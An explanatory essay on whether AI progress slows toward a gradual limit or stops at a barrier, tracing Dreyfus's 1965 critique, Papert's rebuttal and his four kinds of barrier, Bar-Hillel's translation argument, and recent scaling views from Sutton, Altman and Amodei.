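# Does progress on hard AI problems slow toward a limit or stop at a barrier?

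## The question Dreyfus asked in 1965

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Several times, researchers have solved a first batch of problems quickly and then spent years on the next, and observers disagree about what those slow years mean. Some think more work will overcome every obstacle. Others expect each further gain to take more work than the last, or think the methods in use can achieve no more. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described part of this disagreement as a choice between two pictures, an object gaining speed toward the speed of light and a man climbing a tree to reach the moon.

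He wrote the paper for RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California where his brother Stuart worked as a computer specialist. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart as a consultant to assess its AI program, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon headed. Dreyfus gave an informal talk in August 1964, and RAND issued the paper in December 1965.

Newell and Simon practiced what people now call symbolic AI, which programs intelligence as explicit rules applied to symbols and was the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. A symbol is a string of bits that stands for something, such as a number, a chess piece or a word. The program describes a situation in symbols, has rules for turning one description into another, and searches for a series of steps that leads to a goal description. According to a later essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, Newell and Simon had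 concluded by 1955 that such strings could stand for anything, including features of the real world. A rival school simulated the interactions of neurons. Unlike symbolic AI, it took learning rather than problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on statistics rather than logic.

In a search, the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, which computer scientists call the combinatorial explosion. Most programs of the time therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which branches to follow.

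### The four fields

Dreyfus sorted the research into game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition.

Games had produced perhaps the most impressive early work. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played a fairly interesting game by 1955, and an improved version beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs also started well. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. A year later the Bernstein program played on the full board, and Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw then wrote a more elaborate program, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. The only improvement Dreyfus could find in the nine years since Los Alamos was that a machine now played poorly on a bigger board.

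In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a problem-solving program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Two years later their General Problem Solver, which picks steps that reduce the difference between its current state and the goal, solved the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. By December 1962 Newell was listing the difficulties of organizing such programs and admitting that most remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program had also begun with a success, predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

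Translation had the earliest success, a mechanical dictionary in 1954 that converted a text piece by piece. Five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the field over the next ten years, but by the end no program could reliably choose the right word from context. Dreyfus quotes an explanation from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had surveyed the field: researchers solved many problems in the first year, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

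Pattern recognition fits the story less well because, as Dreyfus noted, it had no simple early successes. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognize hand-printed letters, but in most of them a person had to choose the features the machine looked for. In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page. In 1959 the best estimate was five years, and by 1963 a specialist foresaw machines that could read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus thought this field mattered most because he believed progress in the other three depended on it.

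Dreyfus summed up the pattern as early success on simple tasks, or low-quality work on complex ones, followed by "diminishing returns, disenchantment, and, in some cases, pessimism". He judged progress against what researchers in the field had themselves expected. That is fair to the researchers, but it is a weak measure of a slowdown, because work can fall far behind an overly optimistic forecast while the results per year of labor hold steady. His evidence of effort was the translation budget and the nine years spent on chess, and his evidence of results was mostly a list of what programs could and could not do.

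The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, attacked this point in a long and hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He asked how to measure progress and how much of it would count against the claim of stagnation. He also offered a different interpretation of the slow years. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole airplanes, while the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialized problems and could not have built an airplane alone. An outsider who counted finished airplanes per engineer would think aviation had stalled. Papert had a stake in the matter, but his interpretation is consistent with Dreyfus's evidence.

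### Velocity and the tree

Dreyfus opened the second part of his paper by asking what the disappointing results indicated. Perhaps researchers were moving along "a continuum like that of velocity", where progress gets harder and harder near the speed of light. Or perhaps they faced "a discontinuity, like the tree-climbing man who reaches for the moon". The tree came from a joke a page earlier. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the leading anthology of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus remarked, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward a flight to the moon. (In a later version, which White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, quotes, the climber is a monkey.)

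The physics behind the velocity picture is simple enough to work through. An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. Physicists call γ the Lorentz factor. At everyday speeds the formula gives almost exactly the ½mv² of school physics, but as v approaches c, γ grows without bound. At 0.9 of the speed of light the energy is about 1.3 times mc². At 0.99 it is 6.1 times, and at 0.999 it is 21.4 times. So the first 90 percent of light speed costs 1.3 units of energy, the next 9 percent costs another 4.8, and the 0.9 percent after that costs another 15.3. Per unit of speed gained, the stretch from 0.99 to 0.999 is about 32 times as expensive as the stretch from 0.9 to 0.99. Every additional joule still buys some speed, yet no finite number of joules buys light speed itself. This is a gradual limit: a ceiling approached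 ever more slowly, where each further gain costs more effort than the one before.

The tree gives a different curve. Height rises with effort until the climber reaches the top, say thirty meters up and still some 384,000 kilometers from the moon, and then stops rising. The treetop is a barrier, a point beyond which more effort of the same kind brings no further progress, and this is what Dreyfus meant by a discontinuity.

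Diminishing returns means that each added unit of effort brings less progress. It is a weaker notion than a gradual limit or a barrier because it doesn't imply a ceiling. Suppose each further point on some test takes ten times the total effort of the point before. Returns diminish steeply, but anyone able to keep multiplying the effort can reach any score.

This makes the diminishing returns that Dreyfus reported hard to interpret. The velocity picture predicts them all the way up, while an idealized tree predicts none until the top, where progress stops completely. Dreyfus nonetheless chose the tree, and at the end of the paper he has his climber "inching up those last branches", so he evidently imagined some slowing before the stop. If progress can also slow before a barrier, a slowdown alone cannot show which picture is right.

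### How cost rises, and where the goal lies

Dreyfus's either/or combines two questions, each with two possible answers, which makes four possible cases. The first is whether the effort needed for further progress rises smoothly as progress nears a limit, or stays constant up to a barrier that no amount of effort can cross. The second is whether the goal lies before or beyond the point where progress ends.

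| | Goal lies before the end point | Goal lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual limit** | Bringing a particle to 0.99 of light speed: expensive but possible | Bringing it to light speed: no finite energy is enough |
| **Barrier** | Programming a computer never to lose at tic-tac-toe | Climbing a tree to reach the moon |

The tic-tac-toe case comes from Dreyfus, who observed that a program can win or draw every time in such games, including nim. Once it does, more work on it brings no further progress. The curve is then as flat as the climber's, but this isn't a problem because the program has already reached its goal.

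The velocity picture, on the other hand, leaves open whether researchers can reach human-level ability. If that ability corresponds to 0.99 of light speed, they will reach it with great effort, but if it corresponds to light speed itself, they never will, however smooth their progress. Believing that intelligence is a continuum therefore does not by itself justify optimism about the goal. Only the tree picture settles both whether intelligence is a continuum and whether the goal can be reached, which may be why people remember it.

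Much of the quarrel in the 1960s was about where any limit on machines lay. Paul Armer, whom Dreyfus quotes, granted that machines might have an upper bound but called it irrelevant, because no evidence placed it close to the machines of the day. Dreyfus replied that the boundary was near. Papert's view was that a limit has no bearing on research until someone can state where it is. He seems to be right, since a forecaster learns little from knowing only that a limit exists.

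All these curves plot progress against effort, but most people experience progress by the year. On the test where each point takes ten times as much effort as the last, the score rises by a point a year if researchers multiply their total effort by ten each year, and a graph against time shows no slowing. If they only double their effort each year, the score still rises steadily, by a point every 3.3 years. The pace drops when the growth rate of effort drops. Near a ceiling, progress slows even if effort keeps growing exponentially. If an object starts at 0.9 of light speed and its kinetic energy doubles every year, its speed rises to 0.960, then 0.987, then 0.996, with each year's gain less than half of the last. At the top of the tree, doubling the effort every year adds no height.

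Whether progress seems to stagnate also depends on the measure. In a particle accelerator, the particles' speed levels off just below c, but their energy rises with every joule added and has no upper limit. A plot of speed would therefore show stagnation that a plot of energy from the same machine would not.

### Which barrier, and which discontinuity

A barrier of method stops one approach but leaves open whether another could succeed. Dreyfus's images of climbing a tree to reach the moon and using alchemy to make gold are of this kind, because both goals could be reached by other methods. When he wrote, people had already touched the moon, as he pointed out, and had turned lead into gold after they gave up alchemy and worked on the nucleus of the atom.

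Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four kinds and concluded that significant developments in two of them had to await "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only existing prototype. He was claiming a barrier for all digital computers, whatever program they run. The stalled chess and translation programs show only that particular methods had trouble on particular machines. To extend his conclusion to every digital computer, Dreyfus needed a separate argument about information that people use without ever making it explicit.

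Papert thought Dreyfus kept moving from the narrow claim to the wide one. When one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable, and he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Dreyfus's figures give a rough answer for the crudest method, which examines every legal sequence of moves. He put the average number of legal moves at about 30 in chess and 7 in checkers, so looking n moves ahead (counting each side's moves) means examining 30ⁿ or 7ⁿ sequences. For six moves, that is about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. A machine that can just manage six moves in checkers can search only three in chess. A thousand times the capacity would add two moves in chess, and a million times would add four. More computing always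 adds depth, so this is not a barrier in the strict sense, though it would have felt like one to a researcher with one machine and a fixed budget. Dreyfus similarly wrote that the difference in degree between simple and complex systems becomes, in practice, a difference in kind. He also conceded that only experiment could determine how much further progress faster machines and better heuristics would bring.

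Forecasters today mostly use "discontinuity" to mean a sudden leap upward, which is nearly the opposite of its earlier meaning. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gives the standard definition in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015): abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800, then it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds the arguments for a large discontinuity unconvincing. It doubts that there will be a leap on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, but takes no position on whether progress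 might stop.

Both senses can apply to the same history when people replace a slow method with a faster one. For centuries, a message crossed the Atlantic only as fast as a ship could carry it. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

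## The view that intelligence is one continuum with no known hurdle

The researchers Dreyfus criticized assumed a continuum of intelligence, on which intelligent tasks differ only in degree, so success on an easy task is a step toward the hard ones. They did not think they were near a limit of any kind. The phrase "continuum of intelligence" goes back to Paul Armer, a computer scientist at RAND. On his continuum, a checkers program, a child and a mathematician are at different points on the same scale, and research moves machines further along it.

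Armer's remark that an upper bound would be irrelevant makes sense on this scale. Suppose the best program stands at 5 and an ordinary adult at 100. A bound at 20 would ruin the project and a bound at 500 would not affect it, but a program at 5 would look the same in both cases. A critic who wants to discourage the work has to show that the bound lies below 100.

In their 1963 anthology, *Computers and Thought*, Feigenbaum and Feldman admitted that existing programs stood at the low end of Armer's continuum. But they argued that progress could continue, because nobody had produced any evidence, logical argument or theorem showing an "insurmountable hurdle" further along.

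Herbert Simon went further than Armer by estimating how far AI had left to go. In a 1957 talk that Dreyfus quotes, he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. A year later he, Newell and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give machines the extra problem-solving power they needed. Simon's ten-year deadlines passed unmet, which was evidence against his estimate but did not show whether a barrier existed.

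### Three claims about limits

Papert gave the fullest defense of the optimists, although he said he was attacking Dreyfus's reasoning rather than his conclusions. He thought Dreyfus had mixed together three separate claims:

1. There is a limit, somewhere, to what computers can do in principle.
2. AI research is stagnating.
3. The limit lies not far beyond what programs already do.

Dreyfus argued that a limit exists because people can respond to an indefinite number of situations, while a computer has a finite number of internal states. His example was betting on horses, where the jockey may have just fought with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod. A machine cannot check an endless list of such factors, so it will miss some and sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people also miss factors and sometimes do worse than other people. At most,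 Dreyfus's argument shows that no machine is infallible. The optimists only needed machines to reach ordinary human ability, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

Papert thought the claim of stagnation mattered most because Dreyfus used it to support the idea that intelligence is discontinuous, and then used that idea to argue that the boundary was near. Papert first objected to Dreyfus's sample of programs, most of which came from papers in the 1963 anthology, which reported the earliest work in each area. Anyone who reads only about a field's first experiments will find early success and very little after it.

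Papert also thought that outsiders measured the wrong things. For example, Dreyfus had complained that a computer connected to an electronic eye and a mechanical hand took minutes to pick up a block. According to Papert, the experimenters had chosen a slow eye because they could point it at any spot, which made programs easier to write and change. He said different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second. The experimenters cared about how many milliseconds their algorithms took to analyze the data once it was in the computer.

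This is a reasonable account of one experiment, but as a general explanation it fits almost any slow period. A healthy field turns to specialized problems as it matures, and a field that has run out of ideas may do the same. To tell them apart, an observer has to check whether the specialized work eventually leads to better performance. Papert believed it already had, and his main evidence was a chess program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT.

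Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later paper of his was in press, Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was not a significant development because it was not a world champion, then the "near" boundary was above the level at which most people play, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves. If the program was significant, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed for chess, the case he discussed most.

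### Degrees instead of yes or no

The dilemma rested on Papert's objection to Dreyfus's yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". He answered that some computers can play chess to some degree, and that anyone making a useful claim about limits has to specify which computers and how well.

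Dreyfus explained why checkers programs did well and chess programs did badly by claiming that a program could explore all possibilities in checkers "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With an average of seven legal moves per position, a search that deep would cover 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need roughly 2,500 years to choose one move. Papert made a similar calculation with five moves per position and also found the search hopeless. Samuel's checkers program therefore did not owe its strength to exhaustive search, and the supposed difference in kind between the two games was one of degree.

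The same arithmetic should also worry an optimist, however, because a continuum with no gap can still take an impossible amount of effort to cross. Papert was right that quantities matter, but he would have needed a record of how performance rose with effort to find out whether they supported his position. He mostly defended steady progress by pointing to individual programs.

### Four kinds of barrier

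Papert proposed that any sensible discussion of robots should recognize at least four kinds of barrier, which differ in their causes and in what would remove them.

A Turing Barrier is absolute because it concerns things no finite machine can do. Papert's example was a decision procedure for the predicate calculus, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some". Such a procedure would determine in finitely many steps whether any given formula is logically valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none exists. Papert added that people cannot supply one either, so this barrier gives humans no advantage over machines.

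A Theory Barrier comes from what people do not yet know, so a new idea can remove it. In chess, one known method of perfect play is to follow every line to the end of the game, but no real computer could finish doing this. Papert noted that nobody had answered the mathematical question of whether some other exact method would be fast enough.

Economic Barriers stop people from carrying out ideas they already have. Papert located them "in Washington", where the research money came from, and gave the examples of a project that needs a hundred man-years of programming or a billion bits of memory. A billion bits was more than 800 times the main memory of the IBM 7094, a large computer of the period, which held about 1.2 million. He also blamed economics for the slow arrival of print readers, which in Dreyfus's account were always a few years away. He said that building one was straightforward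 in principle, but it had to read more cheaply than a human transcriber. This became realistic as computing prices fell, and several dozen kinds were on sale by 1968. He did not say how many of them could handle the varied layouts of books and journals, the ability Dreyfus had found missing.

The last kind, the People Barrier, is a shortage of talented people with the right knowledge and interest. The gap between checkers and chess programs may be an example. Papert observed that Samuel had improved his checkers program gradually, through more dedicated work than any equally gifted programmer had given to chess. If so, some of the difference Dreyfus attributed to the games themselves came from how much skilled work went into each.

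Only Turing and Theory Barriers can be barriers in the strict sense. A Turing Barrier stops every digital computer, and a Theory Barrier is a barrier of method when it stops progress completely. Economic and People Barriers limit how much effort anyone can make. All four can look the same from outside because results stop coming in each case.

Papert expected Economic and People Barriers to dominate because of his view of intelligence. He rejected what he called the faculty theory, which explains intelligence by some special property of the brain. According to his own "epistemological theory", intelligence emerges from knowledge and abstractly definable operations on it. To interpret its camera images, a robot must know, in some form, about shadows, perspective, the shapes of objects and the physical laws that keep a stack of blocks standing. A system with all this knowledge would be very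 large, probably more than one programmer could build on one IBM 7094. Yet every experiment Dreyfus discussed had taken far less programming than creating a new programming language would. Papert thought it perverse to draw conclusions about the limits of computers from the failures of such small projects.

The argument depends on an assumption about how the cost of adding knowledge grows. If each new fact costs about as much to add as the one before, enough money and staff will eventually solve the problem. But if each fact may also affect every other, going from a thousand facts to a million multiplies the number of facts by a thousand and the number of pairs by about a million. Papert's theory is that an intelligent system must be large, but a funding agency can't work out from that alone how fast the cost rises with size.

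Papert counted as extremists both Dreyfus's followers, who saw a Turing Barrier, and romantics who saw only a Theory Barrier and expected intelligence to emerge from special machines, such as randomly connected or self-organizing ones. Including the romantics now looks somewhat ironic, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose connections begin with random strengths that training then adjusts. These systems are also enormous and very expensive, as Papert would have predicted, and he seems to have been right about size. But the successful large systems get most of their knowledge by learning from data, and researchers had to develop methods for that as well as find the money, so in 1968 there was a Theory Barrier behind the Economic one.

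### What a missing proof is worth

*Will AI Succeed?*, William Rapaport's draft of the affirmative side for a planned debate book, defends the claim that nobody has shown a hurdle. It treats AI as the study of how far cognition is computable. Because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Mathematicians accept such a proof for the halting problem, the task of determining for every program whether it will ever stop, but no argument about cognition has won the same acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

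This argument is hard to fault on its own terms, but it concerns only Turing Barriers. Perfect chess is computable because the game is finite, but following every line of play to the end is useless in practice. Similarly, a proof that human thought is computable would leave open whether anyone knows how to program it or has the resources to.

How much should the lack of a proof reassure anyone? That depends on how likely people were to find a proof if a barrier existed. Let p be an observer's initial probability that there is a barrier short of human ability, and d the chance that researchers would have proved its existence by now if there were one. After learning that no proof has appeared, the observer should believe in the barrier with probability

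p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 50 percent and d is 5 percent, the missing proof lowers the probability only to 48.7 percent. If d is 90 percent, it lowers the probability to about 9 percent.

In the 1960s d was surely small. Papert himself described how little computer scientists could prove about much simpler questions. They didn't know the best way for a computer to solve a system of linear equations, or the least time it needs to find the closest match to an item in a long list. They were therefore unlikely to have proved a limit on machine intelligence, even if one existed.

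Optimists have better evidence when a critic names a specific hurdle and it turns out not to be one. Dreyfus argued that a computer could not use context to interpret a sentence, because each word's meaning depends on the others and the machine would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this to saying that nobody can solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because each unknown depends on the other. The solution is x = 100 and y = 1, so mutual dependence does not make a problem unsolvable, although Papert agreed that ambiguity in language was a serious difficulty. He accused Dreyfus of the fallacy of concluding that no algorithm existed because Dreyfus could not imagine one. Optimists can make the reverse mistake if they conclude that there is no obstacle because they cannot imagine one.

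### Displacement without a route

Feigenbaum and Feldman's definition of progress as displacement toward the goal has a different weakness. Being closer to the goal is a sign of progress only if the route continues from there, and early researchers did not know the route. Dreyfus's tree climber is closer to the moon, but he will have to come down and try something else to get there. Similarly, someone in a maze who always takes the path that leads nearest to the exit can reach a dead end and have to walk away from the exit to get out.

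Dreyfus's example was a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary and grammar. The anthology, as Dreyfus quotes it, called the program an "important initial step" toward discovering the information processing behind comprehension, which he found absurd. Neither judgment follows from the program's performance. Whether it was a step depended on whether its methods could be extended to ordinary language, and answering more questions about baseball would not have shown that.

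Papert had a better measure of progress, which also counted what researchers learned and the tools they built. The Wright brothers gave up the earlier goal of an inherently stable aircraft and built one unstable enough for a pilot to control. Nobody could have judged the value of that idea from the twelve seconds their machine stayed in the air. Greenblatt designed his chess program so that programmers could easily understand and change it. Advances like these can remain useful after researchers change their approach. But they are much harder to count than games won, so outsiders have to rely largely on the judgment of the people doing the work.

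### The view in 2025 and 2026

In his widely read essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Sutton singled out search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computing power. Like Papert, he expected scale to matter, but he wanted machines to acquire the knowledge that Papert's generation had mostly tried to write in by hand. His approach makes the People Barrier less important and the Economic Barrier more important.

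Heads of leading laboratories have since made stronger claims. In *Reflections* (January 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company was now confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence as traditionally understood. In *Three Observations* a month later, he estimated that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and said that more spending appeared to bring continuous and predictable gains. On this view, there is no hurdle, but each step takes more resources than the last. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that public opinion swings between excitement and talk of a wall while the systems' abilities rise smoothly. He expected AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continued, which he said was not certain.

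Both men run companies that depend on investors sharing this expectation. They still have a stronger case than Feigenbaum and Feldman, who could point only to the absence of a known obstacle. Altman and Amodei have years of measured gains and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the data and computing power used to train it.

Sutton, however, does not share their confidence in the current approach. In a September 2025 interview, he argued that large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text, lack goals and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. He doubted that they were the right starting point. His essay predicted that general methods would win, which is consistent with today's most successful method being replaced.

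The current approach has changed. Until about 2024, laboratories improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text. They then added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward, and let models reason at length before answering. A smooth trend across these changes may combine several methods, each of which would have leveled off if used alone. If so, anyone who extends the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding the next method in time. In Papert's classification, the need for a new method is a Theory Barrier, which money can help with but is not certain to remove.

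## The view that progress stops at a barrier

Dreyfus did not rely only on the slow years. He also had an explanation for them, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People depend on three abilities in everyday thinking. They keep a great deal of information at the edge of awareness, tell essential features from accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity.
2. Digital programs lack all three, because they work only on separate, explicitly stated pieces of information.
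3. Some intelligent tasks require these abilities and others do not.
4. AI programs had succeeded only at tasks that do not.
5. The tasks therefore do not lie on one continuum, and the slowdown in every field suggests that "the boundary is near".

The first four steps, if right, show only that a boundary exists, "near or far off", as Dreyfus once put it. He relies on the slowdown in progress to argue that it is near.

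### Three human abilities

The psychologist William James called the edge of awareness the fringes of consciousness. For example, a person may notice a ticking clock only when it stops. Dreyfus thought that chess players use such information. In a report that Newell and Simon had recorded, a player begins by noticing that his opponent's rook is undefended and then works through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and saw no sign that the player had done it by checking the pieces one by one. Simon's group assumed that people search unconsciously before they search consciously. Dreyfus asked why a player with such a fast and accurate unconscious search would stop it halfway and switch to a slow conscious one.

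Dreyfus's evidence about essential features came from the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon had compared its steps with those of a person working on the same logic problem and listed five discrepancies. In one, the person realized that he should have used a rule differently earlier and went back to correct the step. The program just applied the rule to the current expression, and Newell and Simon conceded that it had no mechanism for what the person did. They had also devised a program that made plans, but before it ran, they had themselves sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight. He argued that a second program could do the sorting only if it already had some way to tell what mattered, which would require a third program, and so on.

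Ambiguity tolerance means making a meaning only as precise as the situation demands. "Stand near me" may mean pressing up against the speaker if said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away if said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Recognizing patterns can take all three abilities at once. People can recognize an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one, even if they can't name a trait that all Cézannes share.

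Papert objected to arguing from what thinking feels like. He wrote that people's impressions of their own minds do not show how a machine must work to get the same result, and reveal little even about the brain. Dreyfus had already granted much of this. He accepted that a machine might reach human results in its own way, and that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate them. He therefore needed the argument about the horse races, which holds that the relevant facts are too open-ended to feed into a machine at all.

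Dreyfus also made the larger concession that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. He dismissed this possibility because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. But scientists can learn more about the brain, and engineers can build faster machines. By Papert's classification, the first obstacle is a Theory Barrier and the second is an Economic Barrier, so Dreyfus's claim about every digital computer was a claim about what was practical.

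### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus sorted tasks by whether they call for the three abilities.

| Area | What the tasks have in common | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context are irrelevant; people learn by repetition | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but nobody has made them explicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | None |
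| III. Simple formal | Rules are explicit and a machine can calculate the answer | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| IV. Complex formal | Rules are explicit but there are too many possibilities to go through | Chess, Go, finding complex patterns in noise | Slight |

The associationistic tasks include a word game called geography, in which each player names a country that begins with the last letter of the previous one. Feigenbaum had written a program that learned pairs of nonsense syllables, such as DAX and JIR, much as people do. Dreyfus agreed that it worked but called it a dubious triumph, because nonsense syllables have no meaning to understand and the program could as well have learned that a green light follows a red one.

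Dreyfus's best example of a simple formal task was theorem proving in elementary logic. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that took less than five minutes to prove all 52 theorems Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen. Their own program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of them. Wang's program followed a fixed procedure instead of using heuristics, and Dreyfus concluded that heuristics were a handicap wherever such a procedure exists.

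Non-formal tasks make up most of daily life. In these tasks, people have to decide which facts matter before they can start on the problem, and they usually learn to do this from examples rather than rules. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do these tasks at all.

Dreyfus thought complex formal tasks caused most of the confusion. In principle they are like the simple ones, since chess has rules as exact as those of tic-tac-toe. But a program can't examine every line of play in chess, so programmers have it judge which positions look promising. People use the three abilities to make such judgments. According to Dreyfus, the programmer is then treating chess like a non-formal task and runs into the same trouble. His scheme thus has two gaps, one between associationistic and non-formal tasks and one between simple and complex formal tasks.

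The scheme fits the record of 1965 very well, but this is weak support because Dreyfus already knew which programs had succeeded when he devised it. Stronger support would have to come from later programs.

### Chess and checkers

Dreyfus put checkers among the simple formal tasks because he believed a program could search deeply enough to play it well without pruning (discarding legal moves unexamined). He put chess among the complex ones because it required pruning. His mistake about searching twenty moves ahead undermines this classification, but Papert also had objections that do not depend on that figure.

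Perfect play by following every line to the end is as hopeless in checkers as in chess, so the two games are alike in this respect. For good but imperfect play, both games allow many methods, which reach different levels of skill. Samuel's program showed only that one of these methods could reach a certain level. People could still beat it, so it did not show that checkers programs could do without pruning.

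He also denied that pruning divides programs into two kinds. A program can limit the depth of its search by looking only a few moves ahead, limit the breadth by considering only plausible moves, or combine the two in any proportion. Greenblatt's chess program could consider every legal move for the first few levels and only plausible ones after that. With more computing power, it could search more levels in full. Even searching every move to a fixed depth does not guarantee good play, because the program still has to judge the positions where it stops.

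Papert added that strong checkers players seem to rely on intuition as chess players do, yet Samuel's simple algorithm competed with them. Dreyfus's own table suggests the same difficulty, since it describes simple formal activities as learned by rule but lists checkers as an exception.

Papert's argument is more convincing. Dreyfus had himself conceded that the difference between simple and complex formal tasks "need not be absolute", and since each faster machine moves the line between them, that line is not a barrier to progress.

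Counting legal moves has no bearing on non-formal tasks such as riddles and everyday speech, so the gap between these and associationistic tasks is a separate question. Papert took Samuel's program as proof that a simple algorithm can sometimes match human intuition, but admitted that this might be due to special features of checkers. This leaves a narrower conjecture, that programs built from explicitly stated rules and facts will not master non-formal tasks. That barrier would apply only to this method of programming, and Dreyfus's remark that people learn these tasks from examples suggests a way around it. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that naturally worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Today's neural networks come fairly close to that description, but they run on digital computers,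 which Dreyfus did not expect.

### The box in the pen

Dreyfus's clearest example of a non-formal task was translation, and he took the argument from Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). Bar-Hillel had started working on machine translation at MIT in 1951, and he believed that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. For the survey, he visited almost all the major American research centers in late 1958. He estimated that the effort had grown from about three full-time workers and $10,000 in spending in 1952 to between 200 and 250 workers and $3 million in 1958, but he still thought fully automatic translation of human quality was out of reach.

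Bar-Hillel gave his reason in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The text then says, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers immediately choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer do the same.

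Grammar can't determine which meaning is intended, since both are nouns. More context may not help either. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one looks at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge of the world to the text. A computer could have the whole book in memory and still lack the information about how big a toy box is.

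Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded by proposing to give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

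The infinity is less of a problem, because a program that stores the number eight can compare it with any other number without a list of everything that follows from it. The hard part, which he mentioned last, is finding the inference about the size of toy boxes, out of endlessly many possible ones, at the moment it matters. Dreyfus's argument about telling the essential from the accidental concerns the same difficulty.

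Bar-Hillel also explained why his colleagues thought so little work remained. Multiplying the choices for each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence may give a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. Suppose there are 30,000, and a program settles all but four words, each of which still has three possible meanings. Only 81 renderings (3⁴) remain, so the program has eliminated 99.7 percent of them and the work seems almost done. But picking one rendering from 30,000 takes about 15 yes-or-no choices, and picking one from 81 still takes about 6, which are the ones the program's methods could not make.

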